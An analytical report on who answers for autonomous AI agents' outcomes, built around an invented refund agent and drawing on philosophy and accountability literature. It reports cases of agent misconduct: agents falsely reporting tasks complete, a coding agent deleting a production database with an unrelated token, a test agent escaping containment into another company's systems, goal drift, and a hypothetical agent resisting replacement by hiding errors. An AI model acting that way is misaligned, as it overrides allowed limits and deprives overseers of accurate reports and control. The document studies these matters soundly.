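# Who answers for an autonomous AI agent: human oversight, ownership of outcomes and the handover of responsibility

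## What it means to own an agent's outcome

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues an assigned goal over several steps, choosing many of them itself and acting through tools. Companies give agents work that employees used to do, such as writing software, answering customers and paying claims, and agents do much of it without anyone watching each step. Who answers for the results is an old question. Lawyers, philosophers and students of public administration have long asked it about ships' captains, ministers and large organisations, and most of the useful distinctions come from their work.

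An invented retailer uses an agent to decide 1,000 refund claims a day. The agent reads each claim, looks up the order, and pays or refuses. Over one weekend it pays 200 refunds that the retailer's policy rules out, and the retailer will not recover most of the money. On Monday the retailer learns that several people had a part in this. The company that supplies the agent had changed the underlying model on Thursday. A manager had rewritten the policy instructions and left one clause ambiguous. A human reviewer had looked at a few of the odd payments on Saturday and let them through. Some customers had claimed refunds for things they never sent back. Who answers for the loss?

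The owner of an agent's outcome is the person who must explain it to someone entitled to ask, and who may face consequences for it. The owner need not have caused a loss or deserve blame for it, and may never have watched the agent at work. Everyone involved is responsible in one sense of the word, but that does little to settle who must answer for the outcome in practice.

### The agent and the people around it

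The EU AI Act, the European Union's main statute on AI, does not define "agent", as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out, so the definition has to rest on what these systems do. They break a goal into sub-tasks, call outside tools, carry out intermediate steps without approval for each one, and change something outside the software. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes their working cycle as a loop of gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. The refund agent counts as an agent once it can move money, but a chatbot that only drafts a reply for an employee to send does not. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) use "decided" and "refused" to describe an agent's observable behaviour, without making any claim about an inner life, and this report uses "decides" in the same way for the refund agent.

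Agents differ in autonomy, meaning how far they act without a person. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) attributes autonomy to configuration rather than to the technology itself. Siri and Alexa ask the user for input at most steps, while Claude Code, a programming agent, can run through many steps from a single prompt. If the refund agent pays claims without asking, somebody set it up to do so. Autonomy is separate from what the agent can reach, which depends on its tools and permissions. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also rightly distinguishes autonomy from capability, since a very able agent can still wait for approval every time.

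The developer builds the model or the agent product. The deployer, here the retailer, uses the agent for its own purposes. Within the deployer, the owner is the named person who must answer for the agent's outcomes, and the overseer is the person who reviews, approves, interrupts or corrects its actions. Users give the agent instructions or requests. Affected persons bear the consequences whether or not they dealt with the agent, such as a marketplace seller whose account funds the refund. One person can hold several of these roles.

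Ordinary delegation has two parties, the one who hands over a task and the one who takes it on. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) observes that an AI agent brings in a third, the developer, who sets the limits on what the agent can do before any user gives it a task. Shapira and colleagues use "owner" for the operator who configures an agent and has administrative control over it. In a hobby project, that person is probably also the one who must answer for the outcome, but at a retailer, the engineer with administrative control is often not the person the board will question.

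### Four senses of "responsible"

In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four main senses of "responsible": role, cause, liability (legal or moral) and mental capacity. He illustrated them with a story about a drunken sea captain. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew (role). He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, though he always maintained that the winter storms were responsible (cause). Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning sane (capacity). Criminal and civil courts found him legally responsible, and he was morally responsible for the deaths (liability). Capacity can be taken for granted in the adults around an AI agent, so if legal and moral liability are counted separately, there are four senses to distinguish here: role, cause, legal liability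 and moral liability.

Role responsibility is a duty to see to something because of the position one holds. Hart used "role" loosely enough to include two friends on a mountaineering trip, one of whom looks after the food and the other the maps, an example Karin Boxer recounts in a chapter of Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*. But he did not think every duty was a responsibility. A soldier ordered to pick up one piece of trash has a duty, but we would not call it a responsibility. Hart's best guess was that the word fits complex duties that require care over a long period. An owner's duty is clearly of that kind. A single click on "approve" is closer to picking up the piece of trash, even if the reviewer's job as a whole is a responsibility.

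Peter Cane (2016), in *Role Responsibility*, argues that this sense of responsibility depends on authority and power, while other accounts base responsibility on physical and mental capacities. He writes about public institutions, but his point seems to apply to companies too. Someone who cannot change the refund agent's permissions or order it to stop is its owner mostly in name.

Causal responsibility is far easier to establish, and even a storm can have it. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), which applies Hart's scheme to AI, deliberately sets a low bar by requiring only that someone or something be a cause of the event, not the main one. It suggests checking whether the candidate was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the result. Suppose that the new model, the ambiguous clause and the false claims were together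 enough to produce the bad payments, but would not have been if any one were missing. Then the developer, the manager, the dishonest customers and the agent all contributed causes. So did the reviewer, if a halt on Saturday would have saved the money lost on Sunday. An engineer who has to fix the system needs this list of causes, but the retailer can't tell from it who must answer for the payments.

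Blameworthiness, which Hart calls moral liability, means deserving moral criticism for an act or omission. It usually requires both control and knowledge. In this case, the reviewer would have needed the power to stop the payments and enough information to see that they were wrong. With ten seconds per claim and no view of the order history, the reviewer probably had neither. A retailer that blames the reviewer anyway is using them as a moral crumple zone, a person who absorbs blame for a failure they hardly controlled. Philosophers disagree about whether there can be a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody meets the conditions for blame.

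Legal liability is a duty to compensate or to bear a penalty, and it may arise without blame. The retailer may have to repay the marketplace seller even if every employee acted sensibly.

On Porter and colleagues' view, most senses of responsibility don't apply to the agent itself. AI systems can have tasks and can be causes, but they are not legal persons anywhere, so they can have neither legal duties nor liability, and the paper treats them as incapable of moral duties too. In the refund case, different parties could easily be responsible in different senses: the developer as one cause among several, the manager as the person to blame for a careless clause, and the retailer as the company that pays. None of them is yet the person who has to explain what happened.

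### Accountability

Accountability has its own literature, mostly about governments. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens complained that the word had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He defined it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and defend what they did, the forum may question them and judge the answer, and the actor may face consequences.

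Suppose the retailer's head of customer operations owns the refund agent and its audit committee is the forum. She must appear before the committee and give reasons as well as figures. The committee can question whether her information is adequate, for example by asking why nobody tested the agent after the model changed. It then judges her conduct, and she may face consequences, from an order to change the process to the loss of her post. Bovens holds that consequences must be possible, though they need not be imposed, because otherwise the actor is merely volunteering information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because forums sometimes reward, and because an ombudsman with no formal power to punish can still be very effective in getting redress.

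Accountability requires all of its parts. If the retailer published its refund errors on a web page every week, that would be transparency. It would help a forum but not create one, because nobody in particular could demand an explanation.

More than one forum may judge the same conduct, and they can reach different verdicts. A court will ask whether the refunds were lawful, while an auditor will ask where the money went. A more familiar problem in large organisations is that so many people contribute to a decision that an outsider cannot work out who did what. Political scientists call this the problem of many hands. Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with it: hold the organisation to account as a single body, call the person at the top to account, pick any member to answer for the whole, or judge each individual by their own contribution.

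Naming an owner is a version of the second. It is quick and gives the forum somebody to question, but it shares the weakness Bovens finds there, which is that once the forum moves from judging to punishing, the person at the top may be punished out of all proportion to what they did. He writes that in the frauds at Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, it matters whether someone ordered the secret accounts, condoned them or only processed data. The owner's duty to answer is therefore a good place for an inquiry to start, but it doesn't justify ending the inquiry by dismissing the owner.

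### Watching and answering

People often say "human oversight" when they want accountability. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which polices data protection in the EU's own institutions, defines oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one human operator who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) depicts oversight as a separate layer around the task, connected to it by monitoring in one direction and intervention in the other. Neither description requires anyone to explain themselves to anyone else.

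Accountability without oversight is routine in parliamentary government. In Britain, the Netherlands and Germany, public servants answer to their minister, and the minister answers to parliament. Because the minister's obligation comes with the office, it covers even the acts of officials whose work the minister never saw.

Oversight can exist without accountability. Suppose the retailer's weekend reviewer works for an outside agency on a short contract. The reviewer sees every payment, can stop any of them, and may do this well. But by Monday the contract has ended, no committee can call the reviewer in, and the retailer has named no one else to answer for the payments. Critics think something like this happens on purpose. *Humanwashing* (2026) repeats the charge that oversight policies give public agencies a loophole to adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability for any harms", and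 the EDPS warns that putting a human into the process should not serve to deflect accountability.

Some arrangements fail even as oversight because the overseers cannot intervene. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

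The political scientist Arthur Lupia defines accountability broadly enough to avoid the distinction. He counts an agent (he means a human one) as accountable to a principal if the principal can control it. On that definition, a stop button would be enough. Bovens replies that accountability is only one form of control, since orders, incentives and laws all direct conduct without anyone having to justify anything. The machine case seems to favour Bovens, because if control were sufficient, any device with an off switch would be accountable to whoever could switch it off.

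Still, the two depend on each other in practice. An owner without independent records can explain little. Shapira and colleagues had twenty researchers probe a group of agents for two weeks, and in several cases an agent reported a task as complete when the state of the system contradicted the report. An owner who passed such a report on to the audit committee would be giving a false account in good faith. In turn, people who expect to be questioned prepare for it. And if nobody was watching the refund agent that weekend, the owner also has to justify the decision to leave it unwatched.

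### Approving, monitoring and reviewing

Forms of oversight differ considerably in cost and in what they can prevent. The retailer could require a reviewer to approve each refund before it goes out. Each minute of review per claim would then add 1,000 minutes of work a day, almost 17 hours, at a cost of $800. Or the agent could pay refunds on its own while a reviewer monitors them and can interrupt it. This is cheaper, but it only prevents harm that the reviewer notices in time, and interrupting the agent doesn't recover money already paid. Or a reviewer could check all or a sample of the decisions the next day. This doesn't prevent the errors it finds, but it can correct some and reveal a pattern before it gets worse.

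Approval may be the safest of these if the reviewer has enough time and information. In the usual version, a person signs off a decision that the computer has already made, and the system was never built to respect that person's judgement. Manheim and Homewood (2025) are sceptical of this arrangement in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* and call the result a "veneer of human oversight".

Manheim and Homewood use "oversight" more narrowly than the EDPS does. They reserve it for review after the event or for governance, and use "control" for what people do before or during operation to prevent failures. By that usage, the retailer's approvals and interruptions are control, and only the next-day review is oversight. The EDPS's usage is closer to the wider sense, which covers all three. Manheim and Homewood concede that the distinction depends on where one draws the system's boundary. A factory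 with an inspector at the end of the production line can be seen as production plus outside oversight, or as one system with a human in it. The distinction also shifts for the refund agent if the retailer holds payments overnight, because the next-day review can then stop them.

Reviewing afterwards is the form of oversight that people most easily mistake for accountability, because accountability also comes afterwards. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* argues that accountability is basically retrospective, even when the forum has been monitoring all along. But a reviewer reading yesterday's log is inspecting the agent's work, and no one has to justify their conduct until the owner takes the findings to the committee.

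### The IBM slide

The best-known statement on this subject is a page supposedly from an internal IBM training course in 1979. Its first sentence is "A computer can never be held accountable", and the second concludes that a computer must therefore never make a "management decision". The programmer Simon Willison tried to trace the page. In *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025), he reports that the image probably first appeared online in February 2017, in a tweet from an account named bumblebike. Jonty Wareing, who had also looked into it, told Willison that someone had found the page among their father's work documents. The account's owner later wrote that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. IBM's corporate archives searched several times and could not find it, but this proves little, because branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived.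 The page may well be genuine, but the only evidence is one image and the word of the person who posted it.

The slide's argument depends on an unstated premise, that whoever makes a decision must also answer for it. Ministerial responsibility is a counterexample, since officials decide and the minister answers. So even if a computer can never be accountable, it follows only that someone else must answer for the refund agent's decisions, not that the agent must not make them. The argument may be stronger if "management decision" means choosing the refund policy or setting how much the agent may pay without asking, but the surviving page does not define the term.

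## Whether an agent can hold a goal and answer for it

Some people dispute the IBM slide's first sentence, that a computer can never be held accountable. Some philosophers think machines can be moral agents of a kind. In 2025 and 2026, a group of AI researchers, the economist Tyler Cowen and the president of Argentina discussed or proposed arrangements that would let a machine bear some responsibility.

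Whether an agent can have its own goals is a separate question from whether it can be responsible for what it does to pursue them. Cats have goals, for example, but nobody holds a cat responsible for breaking a vase. Calling a program an "agent" doesn't answer either question. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) warns that software engineers use the word for programs that carry out tasks by themselves, while philosophers use "agency" for the exercise of a capacity to act, which they often explain by the actor's mental states.

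### Three views of what a goal is

Daniel Dennett takes the most permissive view. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. We can work from its physics, from its design (an alarm clock will ring at the set hour), or from the assumption that it is rational. The third way, which he calls the intentional stance, is to work out what the thing ought to believe and want in its situation, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour we can predict this way, reliably and in detail, really has beliefs and desires. The refund agent seems to qualify. Nobody could predict its next step from the billions of numbers inside its model, but we can predict it rather well by assuming that it is trying to close the claim and believes the order number is wrong.

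Michael Bratman asks for more in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). For him, an intention is a commitment to a plan, and it shapes later thinking in ways a desire does not. Someone who intends to fly to Madrid on Friday has stopped weighing whether to go. She now has to find a ticket, she turns down a dinner at home that evening, and she won't reopen the question unless something important changes. Computer scientists later built programs on this model, called belief-desire-intention agents, in which intentions are commitments that the program usually carries out as plans (*Contemporary Agent Technology*, 2025). Agents built on language models can have something similar. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes "language agents" as a language model inside a larger program, with files that record the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations in ordinary sentences.

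On a third view, the goal always belongs to the principal, the person or organisation that assigned it. This fits how engineers talk about goals. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) defines a goal as a specification of what the agent is trying to achieve, and asks who may create or modify it, when the agent should abandon it, and whether something the agent observes may alter it. A goal in this sense is like a work order, which a manager writes and can withdraw. A court looking for intent will probably also look to the manager's side.

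### An agent that keeps going until someone stops it

Suppose the manager tells the refund agent on Friday evening to clear a backlog of 600 claims by Monday. On Saturday the order database goes down. The agent retries, finds that the warehouse keeps a copy of the orders, and carries on using that. On Sunday the manager tells it to stop, and it stops with 150 claims left.

Dennett's view easily accounts for Saturday's behaviour, but two different goals fit that behaviour equally well. The agent may have been trying to clear the claims or to do whatever the manager currently wants. The difference matters to the retailer because an agent with the first goal might treat Sunday's order to stop as one more obstacle. Only the agent's response to that order can show which goal it has, and even then only for orders of that sort.

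On Bratman's view, the agent also seems to have had an intention on Saturday, since it kept its goal and changed the means. Stopping on Sunday is not evidence against this, because the manager's new instruction was a good reason to reconsider, and a human employee would have stopped too. Dropping the goal or swapping it for another without good reason would count against an intention.

*The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) argues that language models carry no commitment from one turn of a conversation to the next, and instead re-create their objectives from the latest prompt. This seems a fair description of a chatbot, but less so of an agent that keeps its plan in a file. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested persistence by asking coding agents to collect a fixed number of items. An outside program checked whether enough of the items were valid and distinct. Claude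 Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI completed many of the tasks that asked for 50 items, but only three of nine in each condition when the number was 100. Newer models have since replaced those tested, and some of the failures, such as submitting duplicates, look more like miscounting than giving up.

In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent agents in a simulated hedge fund had the goal of maximising profit and mostly kept to it under pressure to abandon it. But when they started with the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, they often drifted too and failed to correct course. An intention in Bratman's sense should have filtered out the weaker agent's departures from the goal. These agents seem to have taken their goal partly from the record, which makes it harder to credit them with intentions.

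An agent can also drop a goal only partly. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes an agent that has to return to a carbon-neutral investment goal but fails to sell the "dirty" stocks it bought under another goal. The paper calls this drift through inaction and reports that it is more frequent than drift through wrong actions. In the retailer's case, the agent might stop reading claims on Sunday but leave 40 payments in the queue for Monday morning. A person who had really given up the plan would probably cancel those payments, since they no longer serve a purpose.

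The third view is right about Sunday, when the manager could end the task because it was the manager's. It works less well for Saturday, when the agent chose to use the warehouse's copy though nobody at the retailer had told it to. Steps like this can do a lot of damage. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, a small company that runs software for car rental businesses. Its coding agent was doing a routine task when it met a mismatch in login credentials. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, looked for an access token, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. The deletion wiped the company's production database and its backups. The routine task was the founder's, but it would be strange to say that the deletion was also his goal.

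It therefore seems best to separate pursuing a goal from having authority over it. An agent can pursue a goal, including intermediate goals that nobody assigned, in whatever sense we need to predict and contain it. The principal keeps the authority to set, change and withdraw the goal. An employee's position is similar, which is why whether an agent can hold a goal doesn't settle whether it can answer for it.

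Joseph Keshet would object that even this grants too much. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) distinguishes intrinsic from derived meaning. My thought that there is a dog in the yard has intrinsic meaning because it means something to me, and if there is no dog, I am mistaken. A thermometer reading of 22°C has only derived meaning because it means something only to the people who read it, and if the figure is wrong, the thermometer is malfunctioning. Keshet argues that language models have only derived meaning. Treating a system as if it had beliefs, as Dennett recommends, helps us predict it but doesn't show what its states mean for the system itself. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar but more cautious conclusion. It discusses the argument that a model's words are really about the world because the model uses a mapping between its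 internal states and things outside it. Even if so, this leaves open whether the model does any of it intentionally. None of this would have made a difference to PocketOS, but it may matter when we ask about blame.

### Conditions for responsibility

To decide whether an agent is responsible for an action, philosophers usually ask whether it had control and knowledge, whether it can respond to moral reasons, whether it can answer for what it did and, more controversially, whether anyone can sanction it. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) gives the two traditional conditions as freedom, meaning action without coercion, and an understanding of intentions and consequences.

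Judged by its behaviour, the refund agent meets the conditions of control and knowledge surprisingly well. It had the tools to refuse each of the 200 bad refunds, and it could access the policy and the order history. The hurried weekend reviewer probably had neither control nor knowledge. If these two conditions were enough, the agent would be a better candidate for blame than the human who was supposed to check it. Anyone who finds this absurd must rely on the other conditions to reject it.

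Philosophers disagree most about whether an agent can respond to moral reasons. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) divides them into those who would accept any system with a sufficiently complex functional organisation and those who think current systems lack something essential, such as consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons.

Keshet is in the second group, and starts from the premise that responsibility requires actions that express a commitment. We can blame someone for deliberately deceiving another person because the lie expresses a commitment, however bad, but we don't blame someone for harm they cause during an epileptic seizure, because the movement expresses none. To have commitments, a system needs intrinsic intentionality and must be able to take its actions as its own, and Keshet argues that language models meet neither condition. They compute probabilities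 for the next token (a word or part of a word) and usually draw one at random, which is why the same prompt can produce different answers. On this view, such random variation isn't choice. Writing out several lines of reasoning first doesn't help, because the model then selects among them by likelihood or consistency without recognising any of them as a reason.

Part of Keshet's argument rests on a dated picture of the technology. Keshet describes models that learn by predicting human text and generate text of their own only after training. Developers now also train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to success. The statistics of human writing are therefore no longer the only influence on an agent's choices. This doesn't refute Keshet, who could reply that a rewarded process may still have no standpoint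 of its own, but the way agents are now trained gives that reply little support.

*Against Coercion* (2026) takes the opposite view. It says that current models arguably already respond to reasons to some degree, since no fixed procedure could get a system through demanding conversations unless it tracked what its users want and why. It suggests that a system that can respond to someone else's reasons may also be able to respond to its own. The paper treats weak responsiveness to reasons as sufficient for humans and machines alike, an idea it takes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998). But to hold someone responsible, Fischer and Ravizza also required an understandable pattern of recognising reasons, including some moral ones, and a decision-making process that the person has made their own.

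Suppose we tell the refund agent that a claimant is returning a gift because the person it was meant for has died, and the agent extends the deadline. If it also responds sensibly in fifty similar cases, it meets a behavioural version of the pattern. Keshet would still call this simulation, however many more cases we added. The disagreement is about whether recognising a reason is more than reacting to it appropriately, and nobody has a test for that. Keshet's one piece of behavioural evidence is that a model may defend keeping promises in one conversation and breaking them in another without any capacity to reconcile the two. But people do this too, and a better model might do it less. It seems wiser for a company not to base its assignment of duties on either answer.

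### Punishing a machine

Robert Sparrow's argument in *Killer Robots* (2007) avoids the question of reasons. He concludes that there may be nobody we can fairly hold responsible for what autonomous weapons do, partly because he rules out the weapon itself. To hold someone responsible, he argues, we must be able to punish or reward them, and punishment has to be bad for the one who receives it. We can switch a machine off, reprogram it or scrap it, but if it cannot suffer, none of this is punishment.

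The argument is subject to all the uncertainty about machine consciousness. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, reaches much the same practical result without relying on claims about consciousness. DeBardeleben argues that delegating to a person is reasonable partly because their future depends on how they use their authority, and they know this before they act. For example, a scientist who could make a failing physics simulation finish by loosening a check knows that they may personally face consequences for doing so. An agent with the same job has no career or professional standing to lose. If it takes the shortcut, engineers can retrain it, restrict its tools or shut it down, but the institutional consequences fall on the people and organisations around it. DeBardeleben calls this accountability asymmetry.

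DeBardeleben distinguishes predicting a consequence from bearing it, in reply to the objection that an agent can foresee consequences. The refund agent might predict that 200 bad refunds will lead the retailer to replace it, but this would give it no reason to refuse them unless it preferred not to be replaced. Developers could perhaps give it that preference, but an agent that works to avoid replacement also has a motive to resist shutdown and hide its mistakes. The refund agent would have a reason to keep Saturday's payments out of Monday's report. Some human employees have the same motive, but a retailer would be unwise to build it into an agent on purpose.

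DeBardeleben applies the same reasoning to an incident in July 2026. During an internal test of hacking ability at OpenAI, an agent escaped its test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. DeBardeleben points out that, on the available evidence, the agent was still pursuing the objective it had been given, although many described the incident as a model "going rogue". People at OpenAI had told it to pursue advanced exploits, reduced its tendency to refuse, and relied on containment that failed, so the useful questions were for them to answer.

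The paper argues its case without measuring how well the fear of consequences restrains people, and it concedes that the pressure is often weak. If preventing bad refunds were all that mattered, good training might well work better than a threat of dismissal. But training can't supply an actor whom the retailer's audit committee could make worse off.

### Mindless morality and the comparison with companies

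In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argue that a moral agent does not need a mind, a view they call "mindless morality". They count something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, changes state without outside prompting, and can adapt the rules that govern those changes. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They also distinguish accountability from responsibility, so a program can be accountable for an evil as its source without being responsible for it. The appropriate response, in their view, is to modify, disconnect or delete the program.

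This challenges Sparrow less than it seems to. Sparrow agrees that we can delete the machine, and Floridi and Sanders agree that we can do so even if the machine doesn't deserve it. Their "accountability" also has little to do with Bovens's, because nobody explains anything to a forum. It is closer to causal responsibility combined with repairing the agent. Their scheme is still useful in one respect, because it lets the retailer say that the agent treated the marketplace seller badly, and fix the agent, without first finding a human who did wrong.

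In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Christian List notes that we already treat companies and other organised groups as agents and hold them responsible. A company has no feelings, but it can form judgements through its procedures, including judgements about what it ought to do, and act on them. If that is enough to make a company responsible, it could in principle be enough for an AI system, and Sparrow's requirement that a responsible agent be able to suffer looks too strong.

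The best reply is that fining a company works because shareholders lose money and managers lose bonuses or jobs, and these people can change what the company does next. A fine on the refund agent would also fall on the retailer's shareholders, but the agent's part in it would be only a formality. A company also owns property and has a registered identity that survives a complete change of staff.

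An agent has no such identity unless someone creates it. *Position* (2025) argues that to treat something as an agent, we must be able to say where it begins and ends and to recognise it later, and that language model agents make both difficult. The refund agent got a new model on Thursday and new instructions from the manager, and several copies of it may run at once, so it is unclear which of these we would punish. Where we draw the agent's boundary also affects what we say caused an outcome. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) separates the language model from the software around it and places responsibility on the software, because the software accepts the model's recommendation and activates the tools. DeBardeleben treats the model as a component and places responsibility on the deployer, who owns the deployment. A registry could fix the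 identity problem, so the problem is not a deep objection to List. Until a registry exists, though, the comparison describes a possible future agent better than it describes the retailer's.

### Apologies and explanations

On Monday the head of customer operations asks the agent why it paid the 200 refunds. The agent writes a clear paragraph about the ambiguous clause, apologises, and says this will not happen again. Does this count as answering for the refunds?

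The agent has given an explanation, which is the first thing Bovens requires of an accountable actor, and it will go on answering questions for as long as they are asked. But the explanation may not be true. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats a model's reports about itself as weak evidence. The agent writes its explanation on Monday from the record in front of it, and the clause it cites may not be what led it to act as it did on Saturday. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied sometimes reported tasks as complete when they weren't. Human explanations can be rationalisations too. The head of operations would therefore do well to treat the explanation as a lead and check it, perhaps by running the same claims through the agent with the clause rewritten.

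The apology has a different problem, which is that the agent's promise commits nobody unless a person acts on it. *Asymmetric Communication* draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who treats speaking as a move in a game of giving and asking for reasons. Anyone who asserts something takes on a commitment, and others keep score and can hold them to it. If an employee promises to be more careful, the manager can hold them to that next month. The agent's promise will probably come true if the manager rewrites the clause, but otherwise the next session may start with no trace of it.

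*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the government of Albania claimed in 2025 to have appointed an AI agent as its minister for public procurement. Ministers are the standard example of people who answer for acts they never saw. A parliament could question this agent and get fluent replies, but a vote of no confidence would not harm it.

### Making agents answerable by design

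Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies confer for practical purposes and can take apart. On this view, an AI system could make contracts and face sanctions without having a vote and without anyone believing it is conscious. They would say that much of this discussion is about the wrong question. They propose asking whether it is useful to deal with the system as if it had goals, instead of looking for what a person essentially is.

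Leibo and colleagues' main precedent is the arrest of ships. A ship can do serious harm while its owner is in another country, hidden behind a chain of shell companies. Maritime law therefore allows a claimant to sue the ship itself. If the owner doesn't appear and settle the claim, the court can have the ship sold to pay for it. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner's death. When it finally harms someone, there is no owner to sue. A court could instead seize its operating funds or "arrest" its software.

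They think a law requiring every agent to have a human sponsor would fail. An owner, who holds the agent as property, might escape liability by arguing that they neither controlled nor foresaw the particular decision. A guardian, who manages the agent's affairs much as a board manages a company's, might argue the same. Both arrangements also fail when the sponsor has died or is hiding. The problem of missing sponsors seems the stronger objection, because if the law lets owners off too easily, legislators could change the rule on owners without creating a new kind of legal person.

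The ship comparison also has a weakness. A ship is valuable and exists in one place, and arresting it hurts its absent owner, who often then has a reason to pay. An ownerless agent has no owner to pay, copies of its software may be running elsewhere, and it may have very little money when the claim arrives.

Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson address that last point in an August 2026 essay, which Cowen introduces on Marginal Revolution in *Capitalizing untethered AI agents*. They call an agent "untethered" if there is no workable way to trace its actions to a person or institution that the law can reach. Its creator may have died or disappeared, or may be in a country such as North Korea. A shell company with no assets may formally own it, or it may be the last in a chain of agents, each created by the one before. The essay considers whether the law should require such agents to hold a certain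 amount of capital, and whether this would improve their behaviour.

Capital clearly helps with compensation. If an untethered agent holds $50,000 and wrongly costs a seller $20,000, the seller can recover the full loss. If the damage is $500,000, the seller can recover only a tenth of it. It is less clear whether capital also improves behaviour. Cowen quotes the economist Shruti Rajagopalan, who argues that only humans respond to legal incentives. This seems too strong, since an agent that pursues profit, like the ones in the hedge fund simulation, would presumably count a fine as a cost and try to avoid it. But it might do so by hiding the harm, or it might pay the fine and carry on if the harm is profitable enough. Enforcement is also difficult, because if nobody can trace the agent to anyone, it is unclear who would make sure that it deposits the money. Banks and hosting companies could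 perhaps refuse to serve agents that have not deposited it, but then the duty falls on those companies.

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, went further in mid-2026, proposing to let AI agents own and manage their own companies and bear responsibility for them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that an agent has neither money to lose nor a body to imprison. A company run by an agent could have money to lose, and how much would depend on the capital the law required, but the agent still could not be imprisoned. A court can also fine or disqualify an ordinary company's directors if they abuse it, whereas the proposal would apparently put the agent in their place.

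Several US states, by contrast, are moving to deny AI legal personhood. Utah's H.B. 249 (2024) forbids government bodies from recognising it in artificial intelligence, plants or bodies of water, among other things. Bodies of water are included deliberately, since New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017. Leibo and colleagues use the river as their second precedent, for legal status based on a community's relationship with a thing. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would also bar AI systems from owning property and serving as company officers. Such laws prevent a deployer from shifting its liability onto a machine it controls. That would probably be the most common abuse of AI personhood, but the laws don't help the victim of an agent that no longer has a deployer.

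All these proposals are most plausible for agents that have no owner. The retailer is easy to find and has money. Making its refund agent a legal person would give the marketplace seller a second, poorer defendant and let the retailer blame the agent.

### The expert panel

In September 2026, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) published an international panel of AI experts' responses to the statement "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) reports that of the 29 who responded, 55% agreed, 17% strongly agreed, 17% disagreed or strongly disagreed, and 10% were neutral.

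Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore, one of the majority, pointed out that a system can be autonomous in the engineering sense without having any moral or legal autonomy. He worried that talk of agents "deciding" things helps companies and states to hide the part they played themselves. Amit Shah, who runs Instalily.ai, called the autonomous decision maker "a governance fiction". Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed with the statement and held that governance does not necessarily fail when it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management wanted to exclude high-stakes decisions but thought that treating agents this way "may be just fine" in other contexts.

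The two sides may disagree more in words than in substance. At the retailer, the agent decides refund claims and the head of customer operations answers for its decisions. If treating an agent as an autonomous decision maker means letting it make the choices, the retailer already does so, and there is no obvious reason why this must fail. If it means that responsibility stops with the agent, hardly anyone should want it. We can't tell from the vote which meaning the panellists had in mind, and it measures the opinions of invited experts, not how often such arrangements have failed.

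Some evidence supports Chesterman's worry about language. *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) draws on a study of more than 1,200 managers. When the study presented AI as an employee, managers found 18% fewer errors. The accountability they assigned to individuals for errors fell by 9 percentage points, and the accountability they assigned to the AI rose by 8. This doesn't show that the word "decides" has the same effect, but a retailer that gives its refund agent a staff name and a place on the organisation chart should expect its reviewers to check less carefully.

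### What to give an agent and what to keep

The retailer can give the agent a task, with a limit on what it may pay and a condition for stopping. It can also give the agent a duty to report, but only in the sense that the agent is required to list every payment with the clause it applied and the order it looked up. An employee can check the list against the bank's records. If the list has gaps, the agent has malfunctioned, and the owner, not the agent, has breached a duty to make sure that the reports are complete.

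The agent can't yet bear any consequences for getting it wrong. It has no money unless the law lets it hold some, and no job that it would mind losing. Legislators could let it hold money fairly quickly, but no statute can make it deserve blame. For now, even if the retailer's policy said the agent "takes full responsibility" for incorrect refunds, the marketplace seller would still send the bill to the retailer, and the audit committee would still need someone to question.

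## Whether harm can be left with nobody to blame

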